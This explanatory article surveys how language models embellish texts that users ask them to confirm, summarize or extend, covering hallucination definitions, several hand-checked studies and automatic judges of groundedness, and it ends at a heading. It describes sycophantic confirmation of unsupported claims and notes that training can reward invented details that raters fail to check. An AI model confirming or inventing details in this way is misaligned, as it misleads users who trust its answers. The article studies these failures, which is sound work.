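# How language models embellish documents that users ask them to confirm or extend

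## What counts as embellishment

People often ask a language model to summarize, check or extend a text, called the source text here. An addition is any statement in the model's answer that the source text neither contains nor implies, whether true or false. An embellishment is an addition that neither the source text nor other evidence adequately supports, made while the model agrees with the source text or extends it. Most research on the subject uses the broader term "hallucination", which researchers define in different ways.

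### A note about rivets

In a made-up example, a user pastes this into a chatbot: "The Eiffel Tower was finished in 1889. Our founder, M. Delorme, supplied the rivets. Is this right? Please expand." The model replies that this is right, that Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower, and that Delorme's works in Lille supplied all 2.5 million rivets.

| Part of the reply | Origin | Label |
|---|---|---|
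| Completion in 1889 | The user's note | Restated |
| Delorme as supplier of the rivets | The user's note | Restated |
| Eiffel's company as builder | Training | Recalled |
| 2.5 million rivets in the tower | Training | Recalled |
| A Delorme works in Lille | None | Invented |
| Delorme as supplier of all 2.5 million | A claim from the note, joined to a recalled number | Invented |

The recalled number is correct. Google Arts & Culture's *The Construction of the Eiffel Tower*, an online exhibit by the company that runs the tower, gives 2,500,000 as the number of rivets and 31 March 1889 as the date of completion. It doesn't name a rivet supplier. Workers prepared the tower's parts at Eiffel's factory in Levallois-Perret, on the outskirts of Paris. Grace's Guide, a reference site on industrial history, names Forges Dupont and Fould of Pompey, in eastern France, as the supplier of most of the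 wrought iron. These details provide no evidence for a M. Delorme who made the rivets, but they don't rule him out.

Anyone can look up that the tower has 2.5 million rivets. The sentence "Delorme's works supplied all 2.5 million rivets" uses that number to describe one firm's deliveries, which would take an order book or a contract to support. A reader who confirms the number may well count the whole sentence as checked.

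Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found a similar error in biographies that models wrote from Wikipedia passages. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining the birth year of a swimmer with the death year of an American football figure of the same name. A common scoring method, FActScore, splits a text into small claims and reports the share that a reference source supports. It gave the Hanley paragraph 100%, because each claim is true of some Dick Hanley. Chiang and Lee's corrected score first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, then checks each group against a single person's page. For two of the models whose output they had people annotate, the corrected score was 8 to 16% lower. The Delorme sentence has less support than the Hanley paragraph, in which every claim has a source. Splitting it into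 claims could still inflate its score, because a reference work supports the number, the user's note supports Delorme as supplier, and the connection between them may never be checked separately.

### Where the words come from

A language model writes using its weights and its context. The weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that training has set and that stay fixed during an ordinary conversation. They store whatever the model learned about the Eiffel Tower, and researchers call this stored knowledge parametric knowledge. The context is the text the model is currently processing: the user's message, any attached documents, and the reply so far. The model computes each next word (strictly, each token, which may be a piece of a word) from both. The "1889" in the reply could have come from either, and nothing in ordinary output shows how much each contributed.

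In a made-up case, the author can decide which parts the model recalled, but with a real model this is hard to establish. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that nobody can verify from the outside whether a model has a piece of knowledge. As a behavioural proxy, they reword the question without adding hints, vary the instructions and sampling settings, and count the knowledge as accessible if any version produces the correct answer. The labels became fairly stable after about ten rewordings. The test requires a known correct answer, which the user doesn't have for the address of M. Delorme's works.

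Many products automatically put documents into the model's context, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Chiang and Lee used a typical version. For each name, a program sent the query "Tell me a bio of [name]" to a search system, which picked the five most relevant passages from a copy of Wikipedia cut into 100-word pieces. The program pasted these into the model's context with an instruction to use only the passages and to cite them, and the model wrote the biography. Like the user's note about rivets, retrieved passages are source text that the model can restate or go beyond.

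### What a "yes" is worth

The user asked whether the note was right, and the model answered that it was. Corroborating a claim means supporting it with evidence independent of the text that made it. A newspaper that copies a rumour from another newspaper adds no such evidence. Neither does the model's "yes" about Delorme, because the model has only the user's own sentence to go on.

Probability theory makes the point exact. Let H be a claim in the note and Y the model's "yes" after reading it. Then:

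P(H | note, Y) / P(not H | note, Y) = [P(H | note) / P(not H | note)] × [P(Y | H, note) / P(Y | not H, note)]

A model's "yes" multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the probability of a yes if the claim is true, divided by the probability of a yes if it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model confirms 95 of 100 notes that give the right completion year for a famous building and 20 of 100 that give a wrong one. The ratio is 4.75, so a year that had even odds of being right now has odds of nearly five to one. If the model confirms 90 of 100 true claims about obscure company founders and also 90 of 100 false ones, the ratio is 1 and a yes leaves the odds unchanged.

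So a single "yes" can be decent evidence for 1889 and no evidence for M. Delorme, and the user sees only that one word. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree beyond what the evidence warrants, moves the ratio towards 1 even for claims that the model could have checked against its own memory. The training data might have included an archive with Delorme's invoices, which would give the "yes" some weight, but the user can't tell that from the reply.

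How a model handles a claim it cannot check depends a good deal on the later stages of training. In preference training, people (or a model standing in for them) compare two answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the weights to make answers like the preferred one more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often combine the methods by fitting a scoring model to human comparisons and using its score as the reward. The reward can also come from a fixed check, such as whether a cited passage supports the sentence that cites it. Both methods favour what the raters or the scoring procedure can detect, so a rater who doesn't check the detail about Lille may well prefer the reply that includes it.

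### Definitions of support

Entailment is the usual starting point for deciding whether a source text supports a statement. A text entails a statement if a careful reader who accepts the text must also accept the statement. The note about rivets entails that the tower was complete by 1900, contradicts a completion date of 1887, and is neutral about Lille.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, built the most influential definitions on this idea. They studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles, and counted a summary as hallucinated if any span of it lacked support in the article. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the article did not count. They then split hallucinations by where the material came from:

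- An intrinsic hallucination takes material from the source text and misrepresents it. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Sadiq Khan. A model's summary called Khan a "former London mayor".
- An extrinsic hallucination brings in material that the source text does not contain. Another model's summary of the same article renamed the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith".

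A third model correctly added that the election was in 2016, which the article did not mention. Maynez and colleagues call such correct extrinsic additions factual hallucinations. They are common in human writing too. About 77% of the summaries by the BBC's own journalists contained at least one word that all three annotators marked as hallucinated, mostly because journalists know things that are not in the article. In this original sense, a hallucination is a departure from the source text and need not be an error. The Lille works are an extrinsic hallucination, and so is the true statement that Eiffel's company built the tower.

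The meaning of "hallucination" has since changed. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated, through summarization to its present loose use for almost any fluent falsehood. "Intrinsic" has also narrowed, and now usually means that the output directly contradicts the source. "Delorme finished the tower in 1889" is intrinsic in the 2020 sense because it scrambles the note, but not in the newer sense, because the note does not strictly contradict it. There is still no agreed usage. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, the definition they favour. That definition fits embellishment badly, because a detail can have no support without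 anyone being able to show that it is wrong.

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, avoid the word and ask a more practical question. A sentence is "attributable to identified sources" if it meets four conditions:

1. The system supplies the sentence along with some identified source passages, P.
2. The sentence is interpretable in its context.
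3. Spelled out in full, its meaning is a statement that stands on its own once the time of speaking is known. "He was 25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released".
4. An ordinary listener would, with a chosen level of confidence, agree to "According to P," followed by the spelled-out statement.

The Harrison sentence passes if P gives his birth date, February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968, since the listener can calculate his age from them. Annotators in the study judged whether each answer was interpretable before seeing the source, so that they could not use it to make sense of a vague sentence. They then applied the "according to" test strictly, failing any answer that contained an unsupported span.

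For the reply about rivets, with the user's note as P, "According to the note, M. Delorme supplied the rivets" passes the test. "According to the note, Delorme's works were in Lille" and "According to the note, Eiffel's company built the tower" both fail, so the reply as a whole fails. The test does not check whether Delorme supplied anything, because Rashkin and colleagues deliberately treat the source as given and leave its quality to separate checks. Passing also does not show that the model relied on the passage when it wrote the sentence, which is a separate property called citation faithfulness.

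Some of their examples are hard to judge with a yes or no. One source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the candidate sentence says the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures are for the cinema versions.

Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, want to replace the yes-or-no verdict with a label for the kind of support, for example direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction, or support that holds only under further assumptions. They gave four commercial systems a report on an invented company that contained the words "Total revenue reached $847.2 million", and asked about the company's revenue. One system repeated the bare figure, another quoted the phrase, and another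 rounded to "over $847 million". The fourth wrote that "revenue" was $847.2 million, with the unstated assumption that the user meant total revenue. An ordinary groundedness check would pass all four. Answering a question such as "Is Acme doing well?" goes much further beyond the text, because it requires a standard of doing well that the report doesn't provide.

This taxonomy is a proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether annotators can apply its labels consistently. It also sorts kinds of support, not kinds of error, so the Lille works fall outside it. It does help with the rivet count. The model's sentence follows from the source if "supplied the rivets" means all the rivets and the tower has 2.5 million. In Sarkar and colleagues' terms, that is a deduction resting on assumptions, one of them a generous reading of "the" in a family's account of its founder. They acknowledge that almost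 any inference can be described as needing some unstated premise, so this category can grow to cover nearly everything. For counting embellishments, it seems safest to accept such support only when a careful reader of the source text would grant the premise without being asked, and such a reader would not grant that "the rivets" means all of them.

### Grounded and true

Being grounded (supported by the source text) and being true are separate properties, and all four combinations occur.

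| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | Completion in 1889, restated from the user's note | Completion in 1887, restated from a note that has the year wrong |
| **Not grounded** | Eiffel's company as builder, which the note does not mention | Lille as the place where workers prepared the tower's parts, which the note does not mention (it was Levallois-Perret) |

Which property matters depends on the task. Liu and colleagues describe a model that is given the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. It answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who works on general question answering might call it correct. Liu and colleagues argue that every definition of hallucination rests on three choices, which authors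 often leave unstated: what counts as the true state of affairs, how much of it the model has access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict.

Their scheme also has a third truth value, "unknown", which applies to the central claims about Delorme. The claim that he supplied the rivets is grounded and the claim that his works stood in Lille is not, but the truth of both is unknown. Liu and colleagues define an answer as a hallucination only if at least one of its claims is false, so the Lille claim alone does not make the reply a hallucination. This is why the definition of embellishment depends on missing support. If the user prints the Lille claim in a company history, the firm will have published something it had no reason to believe, even if a historian later finds a Delorme factory there.

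### When an addition is welcome

Many additions are harmless. Maynez and colleagues defended including true background in summaries because a good sports report, for instance, reflects an understanding of the game. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar allowance in its labels for model-written summaries. A "benign" hallucination goes beyond the passage, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, so a reader finds it acceptable or even welcome. An "unwanted" one either contradicts the passage or is untrue and neither stated in the passage nor inferable from it. "Questionable" covers the many cases where the label depends on who is judging. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, annotators reached 0.748 for the clear cases at either end. Agreement fell to 0.58 on a three-way choice that merged benign with fully consistent summaries and kept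 questionable separate. Bao and colleagues had picked summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, so ordinary ones are probably easier to label, but the low figure suggests that whether an addition is welcome depends partly on the reader.

Whether added background counts as embellishment usually depends on whether the user asked for it and whether the answer marks where it comes from. The user with the note about rivets did ask the model to expand. A good reply could confirm 1889 from general knowledge and add that Eiffel's company built the tower with some 2.5 million rivets, marking these details as information from outside the note. It would state plainly that the note is the only evidence for M. Delorme's part, and perhaps suggest looking for an order book. Software can help with the marking. Sarkar and colleagues describe an editing tool, InkSync, that highlights model-written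 text that appears to contain new information and prompts the user to verify it.

If the same user had asked for a summary or a translation of the note, even the true sentence about Eiffel's company would need a label marking it as an addition, because a reader would otherwise take it for part of the original. A request to expand the note does not allow the model to add new facts about M. Delorme either, unless the user has made clear that the result is fiction.

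## What people find when they check model additions by hand

The simplest way to count a model's additions is to have someone compare its answer with the source text sentence by sentence. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues did this for 500 BBC articles, each with four model-written summaries and the journalist's own. Three trained annotators judged each of the 2,500 pairs of article and summary. More than 70% of the one-sentence summaries contained a hallucination. Most of the hallucinations were extrinsic, meaning they added information that wasn't in the article. The researchers were willing to accept such additions if they were true background, but over 90% were wrong.

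Those models were small and trained on BBC summaries. Later studies cover chatbots that people use and a wider range of tasks. In two of these studies, another model did most of the labelling, and people checked only a small part of it.

### Answers drawn from a pile of documents

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, imitated a reporter's research project. They collected 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers on the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. In the summer of 2025 they put five questions to ChatGPT (running GPT-5), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and NotebookLM, a Google tool that retrieves passages from uploaded documents and cites them. The questions ranged from the main arguments for a ban to a point-by-point account of one court case, with page numbers for the testimony. The tools were given 10, 100 or all 300 documents.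 ChatGPT accepted no more than 100, so there were 40 answers in total.

One author read every answer sentence by sentence and graded each hallucination as mild, moderate or alarming. Twelve of the 40 answers (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. Answers with hallucinations contained an average of 4 for Gemini, 3 for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. The paper is inconsistent about whether ChatGPT gave 10 answers and Gemini 15 or the other way round, but the averages fit the severity figures only if ChatGPT gave 10. In that case, there were 36 hallucinations, of which 18 were moderate and 5 alarming.

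Few of the errors involved an invented name or number. More often, a tool described a source in a way the text didn't support, for example by calling an article "written for a general audience". The other common error was what Hagar and colleagues call attribution drift, in which a tool repeats an opinion without saying whose it is. In one case, a senator's view from a hearing became an uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers. A reporter who checks only names and figures would miss both kinds of error.

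The paper concludes that models "don't invent facts; they invent interpretations", but this overstates its results, since several of the hallucinations contained made-up quotations. In one case, ChatGPT presented a ban as American lawmakers' response to Chinese policy, an idea that appears nowhere in the document it cited.

The study is too small to rank the tools. Gemini and NotebookLM gave 15 answers each, and even if both were equally prone to error, a gap as wide as six faulty answers to two would occur by chance about one time in five. NotebookLM did better on one question, which asked for a comparison of a Supreme Court opinion with a newspaper article. ChatGPT and Gemini hallucinated on that question no matter how many documents they had. Only one person annotated the answers, so the study has no measure of agreement, and two readers could disagree about whether a description of an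 article's audience counts as unsupported.

### Notes and summaries of a single text

Doctors did the largest hand-check of this kind for *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025). Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock consultations with family doctors. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, a company whose product drafts such notes. Their 18 experiments used 25 transcripts each and produced 450 notes with 12,999 sentences in total. Two doctors from a pool of 50 compared each sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The paper doesn't give the disagreement rate.

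The doctors found unsupported material in 191 sentences, or 1.47%. They judged that 84 of these could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. Of the 191, 82 were fabrications, 56 denied something clinically relevant, 33 mixed up unrelated topics, and 20 stated a cause that nobody in the consultation had given. The serious errors appeared most often in the plan, the part of a note that lists the next steps for colleagues and patients.

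The 1.47% is an average over very different set-ups. In one experiment, the model broke the transcript into separate facts, then wrote the note from them, and produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes. Another experiment, with fixed headings and a detailed style guide, produced three. Asgari and colleagues also had clinicians write notes from transcripts, and these notes contained slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than the model's.

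A doctor who asks only whether a statement appears in the transcript may let through one that appears there in a narrower form. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for exactly this. They collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. They called a conclusion "generalized" if it had any of three features:

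- It makes a claim about a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It uses the present tense, which extends a result beyond the people in the study.
- It recommends an action.

Two researchers coded the originals and the summaries. A third, who didn't know where the texts came from, recoded 100 of them. Agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect), ranged from 0.79 to 0.95.

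Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalized conclusion. The table gives the same count for four models' summaries of them.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The first three models' summaries contained generalized conclusions 26 to 73 percentage points more often than the abstracts did. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. Across all the models, forbidding inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion, and nobody has established why. For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models with experts who had summarized the same articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for physicians. The odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five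 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles.

Some of these cases are more serious than others. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" counts as an overgeneralization under the coding rules, though many readers wouldn't notice a difference. The researchers also did not ask whether other evidence justified the broader claim. They therefore counted additions, an unknown share of which would be embellishments.

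### Writing about a person

In two studies from August 2026, models had to write a lot of text from very little source material, far less than a consultation transcript or a research article provides.

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, supplied three facts about a fictional user. One user is a software engineer in Seattle who went rock climbing last weekend and whose cat knocked over a coffee. Twelve models then had to write this user a dating profile, a letter of recommendation or a weekend itinerary, choose a birthday present, describe the user's home, or guess what causes the user most stress. With 150 users this produced 143,616 claims. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, acted as judge and sorted them into four classes:

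- "Grounded" claims restate the facts.
- "Reasonable" claims go one common-sense step further.
- "Stereotype" claims rest on the user's occupation or group, such as a "modern and functional" apartment for a software engineer.
- "Fabricated" claims have no basis in the facts, such as the wish to meet someone with a shared passion for adventure.

A person who could not see the judge's labels classified 400 of the claims and agreed with 89.8% of them (kappa 0.863).

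On average, 41.6% of a model's claims were stereotypes or fabrications, ranging from 35% for the best model to 49% for the worst. The rate varied more by task, at 27% for the birthday present, which a model can choose from the stated hobbies, and 58% for the description of the home. Letters of recommendation had the largest share of outright fabrication, 40%, because such letters are expected to describe achievements and the three facts contained few or none. The models could mostly keep to the evidence when Sun and colleagues asked them just to list what they could infer from the facts, and the judge marked only 0.7 to 4.6% of those claims as incorrect.

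The users in that study were invented, so nobody could check the facts of their lives. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) compared model-written scenes with her own life. In 2025 she had used several OpenAI models to draft a gift book of 366 daily entries in the first person, most about a page and a half long and each centred on a remembered scene. The models received a template, two sample days containing some personal facts, and a quotation for each day. A year later, software agents running on Claude searched her two memoirs, published writing, talks and other records for each scene. She ruled on four disputed points herself.

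| Verdict | Days |
|---|---|
| Records corroborate the scene | 12 |
| Real people or places, invented scene | 227 |
| No connection to the records | 108 |
| Records contradict the entry | 19 |

Of the 366 scenes, 354 failed the check. Recurring false claims included that Renze has children and that she used to be an ocean sailor. She calls the largest group of failures "grounded drift". She also notes that a scene missing from the records may still have happened. The models had almost nothing of hers to work from, so a high failure rate was close to inevitable.

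Her rerun of 60 of the days is more informative. With the original inputs, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 produced no corroborated scenes. She then gave GPT-5.4 relevant excerpts from her records and told it to use only corroborated material and to admit when it didn't know. Even then, only 10 of the 60 scenes were corroborated.

It is less certain that "grounded drift" is the main failure. Two other models each re-rated a sample of 60 days. They matched the original verdicts on whether a scene checked out in 95% and 98% of cases, but such agreement is easy when almost no scenes check out. On the four-way verdict, their kappas were only 0.387 and 0.573. They placed 43% and 82% of their samples in the "real setting, invented scene" class, while a later rater, working from excerpts of the records, placed only 16 of 60 there. The rubric doesn't define a setting, and raters disagreed about the entry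 "At Evernote, I was working 80-hour weeks." Renze did work at the software company Evernote, but no record gives those hours. The original audit treated the claim as unconnected to the records, while both models saw a real setting with an invented detail.

### Five kinds of addition

The researchers use different labels, but most of their examples fall into five kinds. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reviewers counted 15 cases in which a GPT model had filled in information that was blacked out in the original note, and 11 in which it had invented follow-up arrangements. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a clinician found that a summary gave the wrong reason for a higher dose of a diabetes drug.

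| Kind of addition | In the source text or records | In the model's text | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented specifics | A blacked-out passage | "Headache" | *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* |
| Stronger certainty | A senator's opinion | An uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers | Hagar and colleagues |
| Wider scope | Two weekly doses of dulaglutide beat a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes | Dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for them | Peters and Chin-Yee |
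| Supplied motives or causes | A doctor raised a dose because the patient tolerated the lower one | The doctor raised it "due to worsening control" | *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* |
| Real details in invented scenes | Renze's job at Evernote | A scene of crying at 2 a.m. over work for three stakeholders | Renze |

A single sentence can fit more than one of the five kinds. The dulaglutide summary drops the doses and the time limit, and adds the word "safe", which is not in the original conclusion. In the reply about the Eiffel Tower, the works in Lille are an invented specific, and "all 2.5 million rivets" widens the scope of what the user wrote. Errors that reverse the source, such as a note that denies a symptom the patient reported, fit none of the five because they replace information instead of extending it.

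The mix of errors depends a lot on the task. Interpretation dominated in the TikTok answers, but fabrication was the most common error in the consultation notes, where causes added by the models made up only a tenth. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, which covers reports on removing blood clots from the arteries of stroke patients, 45% of the hallucinations named the wrong side for a vessel and another 31% got the reopened vessel wrong. These were small models, and a report that repeats "left", "right" and dozens of similar vessel names gives them many chances to mix terms up. The finding from news work that models rarely get names and numbers wrong therefore shouldn't be assumed to apply to reports on medical procedures.

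### Why the rates are so far apart

Published hallucination rates in medical summarization alone range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies. Much of a gap like this can come from researchers counting different units.

The 1.47% for consultation notes is a share of sentences, whereas the 30% for questions about TikTok is a share of whole answers. The average consultation note had 29 sentences. If each sentence has the same independent probability p of containing a hallucination, the share of documents of n sentences with at least one is:

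1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination and errors occur independently, about 35% of 29-sentence notes will contain at least one. Hallucinations cluster, as in the experiment with 54 of them in 25 notes, so the true share of faulty notes is probably lower, though still many times 1.47%. The rate per sentence is useful for estimating how many corrections a year's notes will require, but a doctor about to sign a note needs the rate per note.

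Counting whole responses instead of individual claims would make the fictional-user study's results look far worse. Its responses contained about 13 claims each, five or six of them unsupported, so nearly every response would fail. Each memoir entry was judged by its central scene, so an entry could fail even if most of its other sentences were true.

The rate also depends on how strictly additions are judged. In the fictional-user data, the average is 31% if only fabrications count, 42% (the published figure) if stereotypes count too, and 74% if everything beyond the three facts counts. The judge also had instructions to ignore what the task implied. If the user asked for a weekend itinerary and the model wrote that the user was planning a weekend trip, this counted as unsupported. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their rates are upper bounds for tasks like this.

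Differences in the checkers and the unit of counting don't explain all of the spread. The 2020 news summaries were one sentence long, so their 70% is also a rate per sentence, nearly fifty times the rate in the consultation notes. The older models had learned from journalists' summaries that usually contained outside information. GPT-4 was a much stronger model, and several of its prompts told it in capital letters not to add anything. Comparisons are safest within one study, where the checkers and the unit stay the same. Within single studies, changing the task doubled the rate of unsupported claims about users, and changing the procedure multiplied the hallucinations in consultation notes by 18.

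### What a label cannot reveal

In these studies, "fabricated" means only that the checker found no basis for a sentence in the material at hand. It doesn't describe how the model came to write the sentence, although the word sounds as if it does. The claim about "worsening control" might come from general medical knowledge, since poor control is a common reason to raise a diabetes dose, or it might equally come from a misreading of another line in the patient's record.

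Correct statements pose the same problem. Nearly all of the 12 scenes that Renze's records corroborate are public facts about her career or stories she has told for years. One is that she joined Evernote as its eighth employee. The models could have learned this in training or read it in the sample days or earlier in the chat, and there is not enough information in the surviving logs to tell which.

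These studies also cannot isolate the effect of agreeing with a user. None of them compared a user who asserted a claim with one who only asked about it, so the additions they counted might have appeared anyway. To answer either question, researchers have to change the model's input rather than read more outputs. For instance, they could put a known falsehood into the source text and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

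## Automatic judges and benchmarks of groundedness

Checking answers by hand is slow. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models' citations support what the models write. Two postgraduates needed about ten hours to check ten answers for it, which contained a little over 120 claims. Public leaderboards compare many models on hundreds or thousands of answers each, so their organizers leave the checking to software. Researchers use the term "judge" for the model that decides whether the evidence supports a statement.

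### From an answer to a score

Many automatic checks follow the same four steps. For the reply about the Eiffel Tower's rivets, they would go roughly like this:

1. A language model splits the reply into short claims that each make sense alone. The sentence about the rivets might become "Delorme had works in Lille", "Delorme supplied rivets for the Eiffel Tower" and "The Eiffel Tower has 2.5 million rivets".
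2. For each claim, a program finds the passages of the source text that bear on it. The user's note is short enough to use whole.
3. A judge compares each claim with those passages and labels it supported or unsupported. The note supports only the claim that Delorme supplied rivets.
4. A program combines the labels into a score. One supported claim out of three gives 33%.

Each step can introduce errors. This split already dropped the claim that Delorme supplied *all* the rivets, much as splitting hid the mix-up between the two Dick Hanleys. The label on a small claim can also be hard to interpret. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) give the example of a summary in which the police order Amazon to cease operations, when in the article they let Philips carry on. The label "unsupported" doesn't show whether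 the company, the order or both are wrong. The researchers instead had four large models from 2024 describe a summary's errors in free text. Models that reasoned through the whole summary scored 0.60 on average, where 1 is perfect, against 0.55 for models that first split it into claims.

When the source is very long, or is the whole web, the verdict depends on which passages the judge receives. SAFE, a widely used checker, runs five Google searches per claim and reads only the short extracts from the results. Fan and colleagues point out that it can reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table or footnote that no extract includes. It can also accept a false claim because an extract is ambiguous.

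The simplest judges are entailment models, fairly small networks that researchers train on pairs of texts labelled as entailing, contradictory or neutral. Given the note and the claim about Lille, such a model should give "neutral" the highest probability, so the claim would fail. These models take little compute to run, but Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* that specialized classifiers often accept only short texts or can't do the reasoning that a check requires.

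Tang, Laban and Durrett addressed the reasoning problem in *MiniCheck* (2024) by making harder training examples. They used GPT-4 to write claims that depend on several sentences of a document, and documents missing one of the necessary sentences. Small models trained on these examples had to detect when part of a claim's support was missing. The best of them, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy at about 1/400 of the cost.

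Large general-purpose models can read a long document and follow detailed instructions about what counts as support, but their verdicts depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompt templates on answers that people had already labelled. With one template, GPT-4o accepted 98% of the ungrounded answers as grounded. With another, which included an instruction to double-check, it accepted only 18% of them but rejected 39% of the grounded ones.

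### Omissions and true additions

To find out where judges go wrong, Peisakhovsky and colleagues collected 1,405 pairs of a source text and a summary, and described every error they could find. The errors were hard to find. An earlier team had labelled 500 of the summaries in their starting material as consistent with the source, but 128 of those contained errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four judges, found 67% of the known errors, and 66% of the errors it reported were real.

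The researchers sorted 100 false alarms and 150 missed errors from each judge. In many of the false alarms, the judge reported facts that the summary had left out, although the prompt limited the check to what the summary contained. Other false alarms occurred because the judge did not recognize that a statement followed from the text.

Judges also often miss omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested eight judge designs on AI-written clinical notes, pairing each flawed note with a version without the flaw. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79 to 94% of pairs when the flaw was added or altered content, but in only 50 to 63% when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50%. Detection recovered when the researchers reversed the usual procedure by listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note.

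Added content may have been easier to detect in the clinical notes because each note concerns one patient, about whom a judge has presumably learned nothing in training. In Peisakhovsky and colleagues' summaries, where the judge had often learned about the subject, the most common kind of missed error was a true addition. One article mentioned a Japanese spacecraft that had landed on an asteroid, and the summary named the asteroid as Ryugu. The name is correct, but the judge should have reported it because it isn't in the article.

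The researchers suspected that judges were treating additions as supported by the source text because they matched the judges' background knowledge. They had people replace the true additions with similar false ones, such as another British city in place of London. The source text supported the false additions no better or worse than the true ones, but the judge now caught 88.1% of them. It had missed all of these cases before, so a second attempt might have caught a few even without the change, but that is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

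When checking for embellishments, missing an addition is worse than wrongly flagging an omission, because a missed addition leaves the reader thinking that the detail came from the source text, while a false alarm only means rereading a sentence. A judge that has learned the Eiffel Tower's rivet count may accept "2.5 million" even though the user's note doesn't include the number. It would presumably also accept a false detail that it had learned as fact, such as a popular misconception.

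### Correcting a rate for judge error

Suppose that 5% of a model's claims are unsupported. The judge detects 80% of these, and also wrongly flags 6% of the supported claims. Among 1,000 claims, the counts would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Supported | 57 | 893 | 950 |
| Total | 97 | 903 | 1,000 |

The observed rate is 9.7%, nearly twice the true one, and more than half of the flagged claims are fine. If t is the true rate, d the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and o the observed rate, then:

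o = d × t + f × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives the correction:

t = (o − f) / (d − f)

Here that is (0.097 − 0.06) / (0.80 − 0.06) = 0.05. Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of d and f. The observed 9.7% would imply a true rate of 7.5% if the false-alarm rate were 4%, but only 2.4% if it were 8%. When unsupported claims are rare, small errors in f greatly change the corrected rate, so researchers need human labels for the same kind of answers they are scoring.

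Judge error also makes models look more alike than they are. In this example, models with actual rates of 5% and 10% would show 9.7% and 13.4%, so twice as many unsupported claims look like a 38% increase. The ranking would still be correct if the judge had the same error rates on both models, which is doubtful if judges overlook unsupported claims that are true. Suppose a third, more knowledgeable model also has 5% unsupported claims, but most of them are true and the judge detects only half of the 5%. Its observed rate would be 8.2%, and it would rank above the first model even though it stayed no closer to its source texts.

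Running a judge twice doesn't necessarily help. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses two GPT-4.1 judgements to check each summary of a financial text for hallucinations, and fails the summary if either judgement reports one. If the example above used this rule and the two runs erred independently, detection would rise to 96%, but the false-alarm rate would also rise to 11.6% and the observed rate to 15.9%. Two runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real effect is probably smaller.

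### FACTS Grounding

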